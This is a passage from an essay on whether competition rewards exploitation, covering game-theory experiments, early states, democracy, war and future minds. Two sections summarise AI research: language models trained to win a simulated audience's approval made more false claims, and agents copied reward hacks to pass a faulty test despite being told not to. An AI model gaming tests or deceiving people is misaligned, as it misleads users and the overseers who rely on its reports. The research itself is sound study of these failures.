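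Population size matters because hurting a rival helps only if that rival is a large part of the competition. With two competitors, the higher score wins even if both scores are terrible, but with a thousand, someone who ruins a partner to get slightly ahead of him falls behind everyone cooperating elsewhere. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion lost its advantage once the population exceeded about ten. This matters for contests between states, which may involve only two or three great powers.

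Adami and Hintze found that extortion can also be stable in large populations if extortioners recognise each other and rarely extort each other. Human exploiters have often managed this. Slaveholders traded normally with one another, and conquering armies depended on loyalty in their own ranks.

Exploiters and victims may also belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them, and mention rulers and subjects as another example. When the microbes adapted faster than the hosts, they learned to cooperate with each host as it was, which rewarded hosts that extorted them and rarely changed. With the settings the researchers tried, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

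### When people face an extortioner

A person who notices unfair treatment may refuse to cooperate even when refusing leaves them worse off. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. Nobody told the students they were playing against a program. In theory, the students would earn the most against any of the four programs by cooperating in every round, and the extortionate programs would then earn more than the generous ones.

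The extortionate programs beat their human partners. The harsher one, with an extortion factor of 3, earned 19.2 cents a round, while the students playing against it earned about 13. But the more generous of the two generous programs earned 23.7 cents, and its partners earned about 28. Overall, the generous programs earned 18% more than the extortionate ones.

Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. Every ten-point drop in cooperation with the harsher extortionate program reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents a round and the student's by 1.1 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that they cared about equality. The first move may also have affected cooperation, since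 the generous programs opened by cooperating and the extortionate ones by defecting.

The result depends on whom people think they are punishing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew their opponent was a computer and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and extortion earned more. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than the score for mutual cooperation. A computer can't be shamed into being fair, so these participants had less reason to give up money by refusing to cooperate.

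Unequal power helps human extortioners too. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which one member of each group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while players in groups without an extortioner earned 22.1. The victims could still refuse to cooperate. They might be replaced if they did, but a slave who refused to work risked far worse.

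Rewards for relative success have a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion persisted when players could earn a bonus for outscoring their partner. The bonus made resistance less effective because an extortioner who stayed ahead could still profit when payoffs from the game itself were low. Many real contests, including promotions and elections, also reward relative success.

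Without such advantages, attempts at extortion tend to backfire. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often tried extortion but succeeded only in games where giving in was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, cooperation broke down.

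People who resist extortion in private dealings may still elect leaders who use it against other groups. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, several groups had to reach a shared target, and each elected someone to decide its contributions. Voters favoured representatives who got the other groups to contribute while holding back their own group's contributions.

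### AI models that compete for an audience

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a victim eventually finds out what the other player did, but a customer who reads one advertisement may never learn that it was false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from contests in which deception can go unnoticed. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news.

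For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model to produce more messages like the majority's favourite. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. El and Zou instructed the writing models to be truthful throughout.

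The results for text feedback, which on average won more contests than the simpler method, were as follows.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | False claims, before and after training | Other harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | populism, 26.7% → 29.9% |
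| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | populism, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | encouraging unsafe behaviour, 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | encouraging unsafe behaviour, 1.0% → 1.4% |

One false claim was that a watch case was made of silicone, which its product description never mentioned. Another was that a bombing killed 80 people, when the source article reported at least 78. Populism is a more debatable measure of harm. El and Zou counted it because it tends to oversimplify issues and set groups against each other, but a populist message can be sincere and accurate.

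The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger and more consistent than they were. The 188.6% increase it reports in social media disinformation is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the election figures come from different models.

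The study also doesn't show that the models won by deceiving people. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches as misleading. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain less than half of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Misleading pitches rose by only about three per thousand, so deception probably contributed far less than that, unless GPT-4o missed many milder exaggerations. Most of the deception in the sales task therefore looks like a by-product. If so, a seller who objected to lying could remove the false claims and keep most of the advantage. But the training did nothing to remove them, because it rewarded only what the audience liked.

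The audience was simulated, which is a weakness. El and Zou partly addressed this by showing real people pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. El and Zou also repeated the main experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models still won, and misleading sales claims and populism still rose. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

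A simulated audience can therefore show which messages appeal to people at first sight and how training on that appeal changes what a model writes, but not whether deception is profitable for a business over several years. The simulated customers never received the watch case, so they could not send it back, write a bad review or buy elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and punish fabrication. In Axelrod's terms, they studied a game with no next round, where we would expect exploitation to do best. Some real contests are still like this, such as a campaign message seen the day before an election. The simulation may also become a better model of shopping if people let AI agents choose what to buy, since the simulated customer would then be much like the real one.

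### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

In the evolutionary models, a strategy spreads because it scores well. Vaid (2026) shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that AI agents may copy misconduct with much less encouragement. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specifically to pass a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone still cheated.

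In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too. A record with an accepted cheat gave agents a sign that cheating was allowed and a working method for passing the test, and the "accepted" label alone made a large difference. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. So we can't infer that a practice was succeeding just from its spread among such agents.

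Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels showing what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

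The agents were not competing for money or survival, so these experiments provide little evidence about which AI systems would win a market. The habit also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the results come from one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the difference between the companies' models may not be stable. Vaid also cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

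## Rule by domination: early states, autocracies and democracies

Extortion did best in simulations with few competitors, and usually only a handful of states have been strong enough to threaten the rest. If rulers who dominate their people can raise larger armies or collect more tax than other rulers, domination could spread across the world even though hardly anyone likes living under it.

Rule by domination seems to have succeeded for most of recorded history. The largest states were monarchies and empires whose subjects had no peaceful way to remove their rulers. Over the last century and a half, though, several of the richest and most powerful states have been democracies. People can easily reach opposite conclusions about whether domination succeeds if they look at only the ancient or only the modern record.

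### Were the first farmers worse off?

Arguments that competition made people's lives worse often begin with farming, which supported the first states. Jared Diamond called adopting it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", and Assadi's argument about farming also assumes that early farmers were worse off than foragers. Recent studies have weakened the evidence for this assumption.

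Much of the evidence comes from height, since children who go hungry or are often ill grow less. Older studies found that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than earlier foragers there. But migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and height is partly inherited, so the farmers may have been shorter for genetic reasons.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes using bones and DNA from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans. They predicted each person's height from DNA and compared it with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to foragers, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than their DNA predicted. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. After the researchers also adjusted for broader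 differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which chance would produce 12% of the time. The sample included only 23 foragers. The DNA predictions also explained only about 8% of the variation in height, so inherited differences could account for some of the remaining gap.

Larger studies also suggest that the decline was smaller and less general than Diamond thought. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) used the thigh bones of 659 people and found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, partly because of their genes. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some regions, people had become shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China,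 where people domesticated crops themselves over thousands of years, body size stayed fairly stable. Diamond's account fits central and southeast Europe better, where *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) found impaired growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Farming may also have required more work for each meal. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, Bowles (2011) estimated, mostly from records of recent societies, how much food an hour of labour produced for foragers and for farmers with hand tools. He subtracted seed, husks and storage losses from the farmers' output and counted the time they spent husking and grinding, which was sometimes half of all their work. Farmers got 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers 1,662, so getting 2,000 kilocalories took about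 an hour and 55 minutes of farming or an hour and 12 minutes of foraging.

Farmers also depended on fewer species, so they were more exposed to a bad year, and they had to wait for the harvest. After adjusting for this risk and delay, Bowles estimated that farming returned 58% as much as foraging. Most of the biases in his data favour the farmers. For example, modern cereals are much more productive than the first crops, and recent foragers mostly live on poor land. But the estimate for foragers is based on a few groups with very different returns, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance in one of his two tests.

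A foraging family could still gain by planting a little, because it would give up its least productive foraging first, but that doesn't explain why whole societies stopped foraging. Bowles suggests that settled parents could raise more children, and that farmers armed themselves heavily because their grain and animals attracted raiders. Either would help farmers take land from foragers, even if each farmer worked longer for a worse diet. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* does find smaller bodies and growing populations together in the central Mediterranean.

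This is some evidence that competition between societies favors larger populations at the expense of welfare. It doesn't yet show that competition favors domination, since a village can farm without a ruler.

### Grain, captives and the first states

The first states appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC, more than four thousand years after people there began to settle and grow crops. In *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James C. Scott (2017) argued that these states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. It ripens above ground at a predictable time, and officials can measure, store and move it. Cassava and potatoes are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until the tax collector has gone.

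Early rulers also had trouble keeping their subjects, who faced taxes, forced labour and epidemics and could often escape to marshes or hills. Scott thinks rulers raided for captives, resettled conquered peoples and held debtors in bondage to replace the people they lost. He also suggests that city walls served partly to keep taxpayers in. He cites an estimate that about 9,000 women, many of them captives or dependants, worked in the textile workshops of Uruk, one of the first cities.

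The argument about grain has statistical support. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) found more complex hierarchies where cereals yielded much more than roots and tubers, but not where land was simply more productive. The evidence on captives is less certain, because temple and palace records list workers and their rations but don't always show who was free to leave. Historians disagree about how many were slaves, and some people probably came to cities willingly, for protection or food.

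If Scott is right, the first states were ruthless in the sense used here, because they gained labour and soldiers by capturing people. But they were not overwhelmingly successful, since many collapsed, and Scott suspects that their former subjects were often better off afterwards. He estimates that a large part of humanity paid no regular taxes until about 1600.

War may explain why states kept growing. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to test rival theories of why large, complex societies grew. It compared more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes. The best-supported combination was productive agriculture and new military technology, most notably iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

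That measure of war is indirect. According to Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time*, the researchers used the variety and sophistication of a society's weapons as a proxy for how intensely societies fought each other. But a large state can afford more weapons even if war did not make it large. Measuring causes at an earlier date than their effects reduces this problem but does not remove it. There has also been little independent confirmation. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, from November 2026, lists eight quantitative works on how social complexity evolved, six of which use Seshat.

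The results of *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* also provide little evidence about how rulers treated people. "Complexity" includes government institutions, infrastructure and writing, which a state can acquire by enslaving its neighbours or by protecting them. If war favours large states, it favours whatever helps a state grow, which may include domination but also roads, reliable courts and loyal soldiers.

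Turchin's *Is war creative* describes a public debate that included a more hopeful claim, that war created huge states and eventually made people's lives more peaceful. A large state can stop fighting between villages that used to raid each other, but that doesn't make the state gentler towards outsiders. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, a cross-cultural study from December 2025, found no strong relationship in either direction.

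### Resistance to rulers

Domination also gives people a reason to resist. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *The Perpetual Struggle*, argues that the contest between rulers and those who resist them has shaped political institutions since the earliest human societies. In foraging bands, a man who tries to control the others usually faces ridicule, shunning or exile, and sometimes the group kills him. This works because the members know and need each other, and because every man has a weapon that can kill at a distance. (It did not always protect women from men.)

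These methods failed in the kingdoms that arose five or six thousand years ago, where some rulers claimed to be gods. Resisters had to cooperate with strangers, who might betray them or stay at home and let others take the risk. The rulers were also more useful than a bully in a foraging band. They organised cooperation on a large scale, and a population that removed its ruler risked losing it. But they took an unfair share of the benefits, so Buchanan describes them as part parasite and part symbiote.

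But no ruler can control a large society alone. He needs officials and soldiers, who cooperate more reliably if they think his power is legitimate. Rulers therefore justify their power in moral terms, which gives their opponents a standard to judge them by. If a king claims to rule for the general welfare, his critics can ask whether he does. Buchanan notes that from the late seventeenth century, the divine right of kings lost ground in Europe to the idea that rulers must keep the peace, protect natural rights and promote the general welfare. Domination also weakened the rulers who relied on it, because it united people against them.

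Buchanan doesn't claim that resisters always win or that they improve things when they do. He cites the Russian and Chinese revolutions as successful resistance that produced new domination. He also doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds, but the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) do in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. People may have chosen nonviolence where the government was already weak, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it was, but mass resistance was clearly a serious threat to rulers.

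Nonviolent resistance may be a smaller threat to governments now. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. One reason she gave was that governments had become better at dividing and infiltrating them. This fits Buchanan's comparison of the struggle to an arms race, in which each side adapts to the other, so past victories over domination are an uncertain guide to future ones.

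### Democracy and growth

In *The End of History?* (1989), written as communist power was weakening in eastern Europe, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government". He reasoned that fascism and communism had failed and that no other system still had a serious claim to be better for everyone, though he did not expect wars and dictatorships to disappear.

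Fukuyama's 1992 book *The End of History and the Last Man* gave two reasons for the trend. The first was that military and economic competition forces states to adopt modern science and, eventually, markets. But he acknowledged that this pressure doesn't necessarily lead to democracy, since authoritarian states can industrialise too. The second reason, and his main explanation for democracy, was people's desire to be recognised as equals. On his account, competition alone would not be enough to make good government win.

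Later research suggests that democracy does help economies grow. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so faster growth after democratisation might be a recovery that would have happened anyway. To account for this, the researchers adjusted for each country's income over the previous four years, as well as its lasting characteristics. They estimated that after about 25 years, a country that became democratic was roughly 20% richer per person than it would otherwise have been.

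They also used the fact that democracy tends to spread in regional waves. When neighbouring dictatorships fall, a country becomes more likely to democratise for reasons that may have little to do with its own economy. They found a positive effect this way too. The estimate could still be wrong if whatever is spreading through the region, such as new trade or foreign aid, raises incomes directly.

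Other researchers dispute the result. Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016), in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, asked 165 country experts why each transition had happened. Among transitions that the experts did not attribute to economic conditions, they found no effect on growth. On the other hand, Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with the increase in night-time light seen from satellites and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. Correcting for that would make democracies look better by comparison.

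A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year. That matters a good deal to a country's people, but it is small compared with the differences in size between countries. If a democracy of 50 million people raises its income per person from 100 to 120, a neighbouring autocracy of 200 million people with an income of 50 each still has an economy two-thirds larger. If the autocracy can spend a similar share of its economy on its army, better government will not be enough to protect the democracy.

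### Democracies at war

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted victories and defeats in wars between states since 1816, leaving out draws.

| Type of government | Wars won by the side that attacked | Wars won by the side under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed governments | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
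| Dictatorships | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Reiter and Stam gave two explanations for democracies' advantage in war. Elected leaders fear losing office after a defeat, so they start wars only when they expect to win. Soldiers from democracies also seem to fight with more initiative and better leadership. But if a war went on for more than about a year and a half, democracies lost this advantage and became more likely to settle for a draw.

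Alexander Downes (2009) questioned the result in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* He put draws back into the data, since a government that starts a war and only manages a draw has not chosen well. He also separated states that joined a war already under way from the original attackers and defenders. With these changes, democracies were not significantly more likely to win. His main example was Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War in 1965 although his advisers offered little hope of a quick victory. Reiter and Stam rejected these criticisms in a published reply. The data include only 15 wars started by democracies, so a few decisions about classification can change the result considerably.

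Even if democracies win more often, their victories are not always victories over domination. The American war against Mexico in 1846–48 counts as a win for a democracy, but it was a war of conquest by a state that still allowed slavery.

The choice of wars also matters, because a few contests between great powers affected the world far more than the others. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, the military historian Azar Gat (2007) argued that democracies won those contests largely by luck. He made an exception for the communist powers, whose economies he thought were less efficient. But Germany and Japan were capitalist and authoritarian, and had effective economies and armies. In his view, they lost because they were medium-sized countries with limited resources, while the United States was enormous.

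Estimates of national income in 1938, which Mark Harrison collected in *The Economics of World War II* (1998), support Gat on this point. In billions of 1990 dollars, Britain and France together had about 470, Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan together had 686, and the United States alone had 800. Without the United States, the other democracies would probably have lost or been left with a much worse peace. Even with its help, they relied on the Soviet Union, a dictatorship that ran a vast system of forced labour. The Soviet Union had an income of 359 and did most of the fighting against Germany on land.

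The size of the United States wasn't entirely luck, however. Its political freedom and high wages helped attract more than 30 million immigrants in the century before 1920. *The Myth of the Autocratic Revival* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2009) also argued against Gat that liberal states have lasting advantages, including their ability to work together. Germany and Japan, by contrast, coordinated badly with each other, and Germany's brutality in occupied countries turned many possible supporters into enemies. But the United States also grew by taking land from Native Americans and Mexico. Good institutions and ruthless strategies therefore both contributed to its size, and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

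### A small and uneven sample

Carlsmith's objection that a century is too short a trial for political systems looks stronger given how few major contests there were. Liberal powers were on the winning side in the First World War, the Second World War and the Cold War. If each result had been a coin toss, they would have won all three one time in eight. The results also weren't independent, since the United States helped to win each of them. And the liberal side included the Russian Empire at the start of the First World War and the Soviet Union for most of the Second.

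This objection applies less to the growth studies, which have many more cases. But they compare governments that existed in the late twentieth century, while Carlsmith is worried about political systems that nobody has tried, or that would work only with future technology. In the ForeCast interview he suggests that the most efficient regime might exploit its workers, a possibility that no study of past democracies and dictatorships can rule out.

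In the same interview he compares people who trust competition because it produced them to a middle-sized fish. The fish is glad that small fish gave rise to it, but it would be unwise to create a bigger fish, which would eat it. Similarly, competition may have produced liberal democracy and may later produce something that replaces it. The analogy shows only that this is possible, since competition can also keep favouring the same thing for a long time.

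Going further back enlarges the sample but makes the tracking claim look worse. Large agrarian states existed for about five thousand years, and most relied on serfs, slaves or other subjects with few rights. Athens and the Roman Republic gave many citizens a share in power, but both held huge numbers of slaves, and kings or emperors eventually ruled their territory. If we gave every century equal weight, domination would look like the normal result of competition between states, and modern democracy like an exception.

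Equal weight is probably a mistake, though, because industry changed what makes a state powerful. A ruler who lives off grain can force people to grow it and can see whether they have done so. It is harder to force an engineer to have a good idea, and educated workers are also harder to rule because they can read, travel and organise. Both changes would favour freer societies, which may be why democracies did so badly before 1800 and so well afterwards. But if the link between freedom and power depends this much on technology, another change in technology could reverse it.

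The current number of democracies doesn't settle the matter either. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy but many others still call a democracy, accounts for about 18 of those percentage points. V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgments. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy.

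Most of the recent losses of democracy that V-Dem reports also happened inside countries, as elected leaders weakened courts, the press and their opponents. These leaders were competing with other politicians in their own state, and a leader can win that competition while making the state poorer or weaker. A fall in the number of democracies is therefore not good evidence that autocracies beat them in contests between states.

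### Rulers who need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a reason to think the modern pattern may not last. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. If AI systems supplied most of these instead, a government could fund itself without keeping its citizens healthy, educated or content. Citizens would also lose much of their power to resist, since a strike or a refusal to serve would no longer do much damage.

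Carlsmith makes a related point about markets in the ForeCast interview. Firms meet people's needs when those people have money to spend. If most people lost their share of the wealth, firms could compete just as hard while largely ignoring them.

Some history supports the argument. In February 1918, with millions of men in the army, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war, so wartime need was not the only cause.

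Oil provides a better test, because a government with enough oil money needs little tax from its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that oil countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that a country did not become less democratic when its oil income rose. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. In the years after that, they found, oil did seem to help dictators stay in power.

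These studies give moderate support to the claim that rulers treat their people better when they need money from them. But oil states still need some of their people as soldiers, police and officials. No ruler has ever been able to replace those people too, so the evidence from oil states might understate the danger from a government that could.

The early states show the main weakness in the argument. Their rulers badly needed labour, and according to Scott this is why they captured people and tried to stop them leaving. The Russian state turned peasants into serfs for much the same reason. A ruler's need for workers helps the workers only if they can leave, strike or fight. Otherwise it gives him a reason to hold them by force. A ruler who no longer needed workers would have less reason to enslave them, but would also lose less by letting them starve.

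People can also keep some protection after a government stops needing their work. Retired people in democracies pay less tax than they did while working and rarely serve in armies, but governments spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one. These cases suggest that institutions can protect people who have little economic power. But in both cases, the officials and soldiers needed to carry out a seizure of power were still citizens, who had their own votes to lose and parents who drew pensions.

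## Does competition destroy good values or produce them?

Competition between states may have helped spread both serfdom and liberal democracy, so we can't tell from history alone where much longer and fiercer competition would lead. Writers on the far future have asked which minds would win if people could copy and redesign minds as easily as software. Some expect the winners to have lost everything that makes life worth living. Others argue that competition made humans kind and could do the same for their successors.

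### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which trusts evolution to keep producing good results because it has already led from simple replicators to beings who love each other and write music. His first objection is that survivors would see a record of progress even if progress was unlikely. If life on 999 planets out of 1,000 died out before anyone evolved who could think about its history, the thinkers on the last planet would still look back on a long record of progress, so that record is almost no evidence that progress was likely. His second objection is that even if progress was inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may change.

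Bostrom's first scenario starts with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Uploads then begin to trade mental skills. An upload that seldom needs arithmetic rents a module for it, and others rent modules for language or decision-making. An upload that insists on doing all its own thinking slowly loses business to cheaper rivals. Eventually modules assembled for each job do nearly all the work, and perhaps none of these assemblies is conscious. If so, the economy would be richer and more complex than ours, but there would be no conscious beings to benefit from it.

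Human-like minds might be the most efficient arrangement, for instance if a language module works well only with the decision-making module it was made for. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds evolved under limits that software would not have, such as very slow communication between brains.

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Friendship, humour and play helped our ancestors survive, but they may not help minds whose job is to make tiny improvements to an economic statistic. Some of these activities might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail did. Bostrom doubts it, because programs that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays. Showing off is also often worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs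 in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

Minds that keep their friendships and hobbies could lose this kind of contest without dying out. They might keep their property forever while others claim the rest of the galaxy, so their share of all resources falls from a half to a millionth. Bostrom calls that a disaster too, because the resources the others claimed could have supported good lives. Someone who cares mainly about how well existing people fare could reasonably disagree.

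Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, though he doesn't claim that either is likely. He also rejects the idea that the fitter minds would deserve to win. A plague that killed all mammals would have proved fitter than mammals, and the outcome would still be terrible. If evolution is heading towards one of these worlds, he thinks only a singleton could prevent it.

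### Hanson's emulated workers

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the economics of uploading in a 1994 article that Bostrom cites, and later described a society of emulated minds, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Take a programmer who earns $50 an hour, and suppose the computer needed to run her emulation costs $2 an hour. At first, each extra copy earns $48 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will keep making copies until programmers' pay falls to little more than $2. Human programmers can then no longer earn enough to feed themselves. Some people might refuse to be copied, but the work would then go to copies of people who agreed.

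Bostrom thinks today's high incomes depend on people having fewer children than they could support and on children taking years to grow up. A copy of an uploaded mind is an adult at once. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than eight billion after 33 days, and a government that guaranteed each an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long. Even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while the population would grow exponentially.

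Hanson thinks most of these lives would still be worth living. An em on a subsistence wage need not be hungry, ill or cold, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost very little to run. Most people in history also lived near subsistence, and few of them seem to have wished they had never been born. Employers would mainly copy people who work long hours willingly, who are often fairly content. There would also be an enormous number of ems, which matters to anyone who thinks more good lives make a better world.

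Domar's theory of slavery gives Hanson some support. Owning workers is profitable when free workers can demand much more than their keep. Ems could not demand that much, because anyone could copy them, so an employer would gain little by enslaving an em that was willing to work for its running costs. Force could still be profitable if it made ems work harder than they would choose to, as it did with enslaved people in the cotton fields.

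Hanson's defence is strongest if people can copy minds but can't redesign them much, which is roughly what he assumes. Ordinary human minds work badly without rest and company, so even a greedy employer has to provide some. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith argues that a firm may offer holidays because they make its staff more productive, but once it can build minds that don't need holidays, it has no reason to offer them.

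### Alexander's fish farms

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave this pessimism its best-known form in a 2014 blog post, *Meditations on Moloch*, named after a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms that would each earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 through his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off his filter, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

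Alexander thought the same thing happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up displace those who don't, until everyone has lost it and nobody is ahead. He named four things that have slowed this process. Some societies have had resources to spare. Bodies have limits, so a slaveholder who never let his slaves sleep would get less work out of them. Firms and governments have had to please customers and voters. Finally, people can sometimes agree to stop. Technology could remove the bodily limits, and perhaps the need for customers and voters.

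The fish farmers all want the filters back on, so an enforceable agreement would solve their problem. Bostrom's scenarios are harder to prevent this way, because minds that never wanted friendship would lose nothing if it disappeared and so would have little reason to agree to protect it.

### Pain as a tool

Bostrom's bored workers need not be in pain. But if pain makes workers more productive, competition could fill the world with suffering minds, and that would be worse than an empty world.

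An em would have the human capacity for pain, so an employer could threaten it without having to design anything. The danger is less obvious for minds built from scratch. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger AI that learn from reward and punishment and might resemble the pain systems of animal brains closely enough to suffer. If they were useful, an AI could run them in huge numbers, and Tomasik fears that profit and power would outweigh pity. The AI's goal would make little difference, because even an AI that only made paperclips would need programs to run its mines and factories.

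It is very uncertain whether such programs could suffer. Tomasik's *What Are Suffering Subroutines* finds no sharp boundary between human minds and simpler programs that take in information, process it and act towards a goal. His *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that automated stock trading may be slightly conscious. Few people would go that far, and even if minds and programs differ only in degree, the difference could be large enough that the programs feel nothing.

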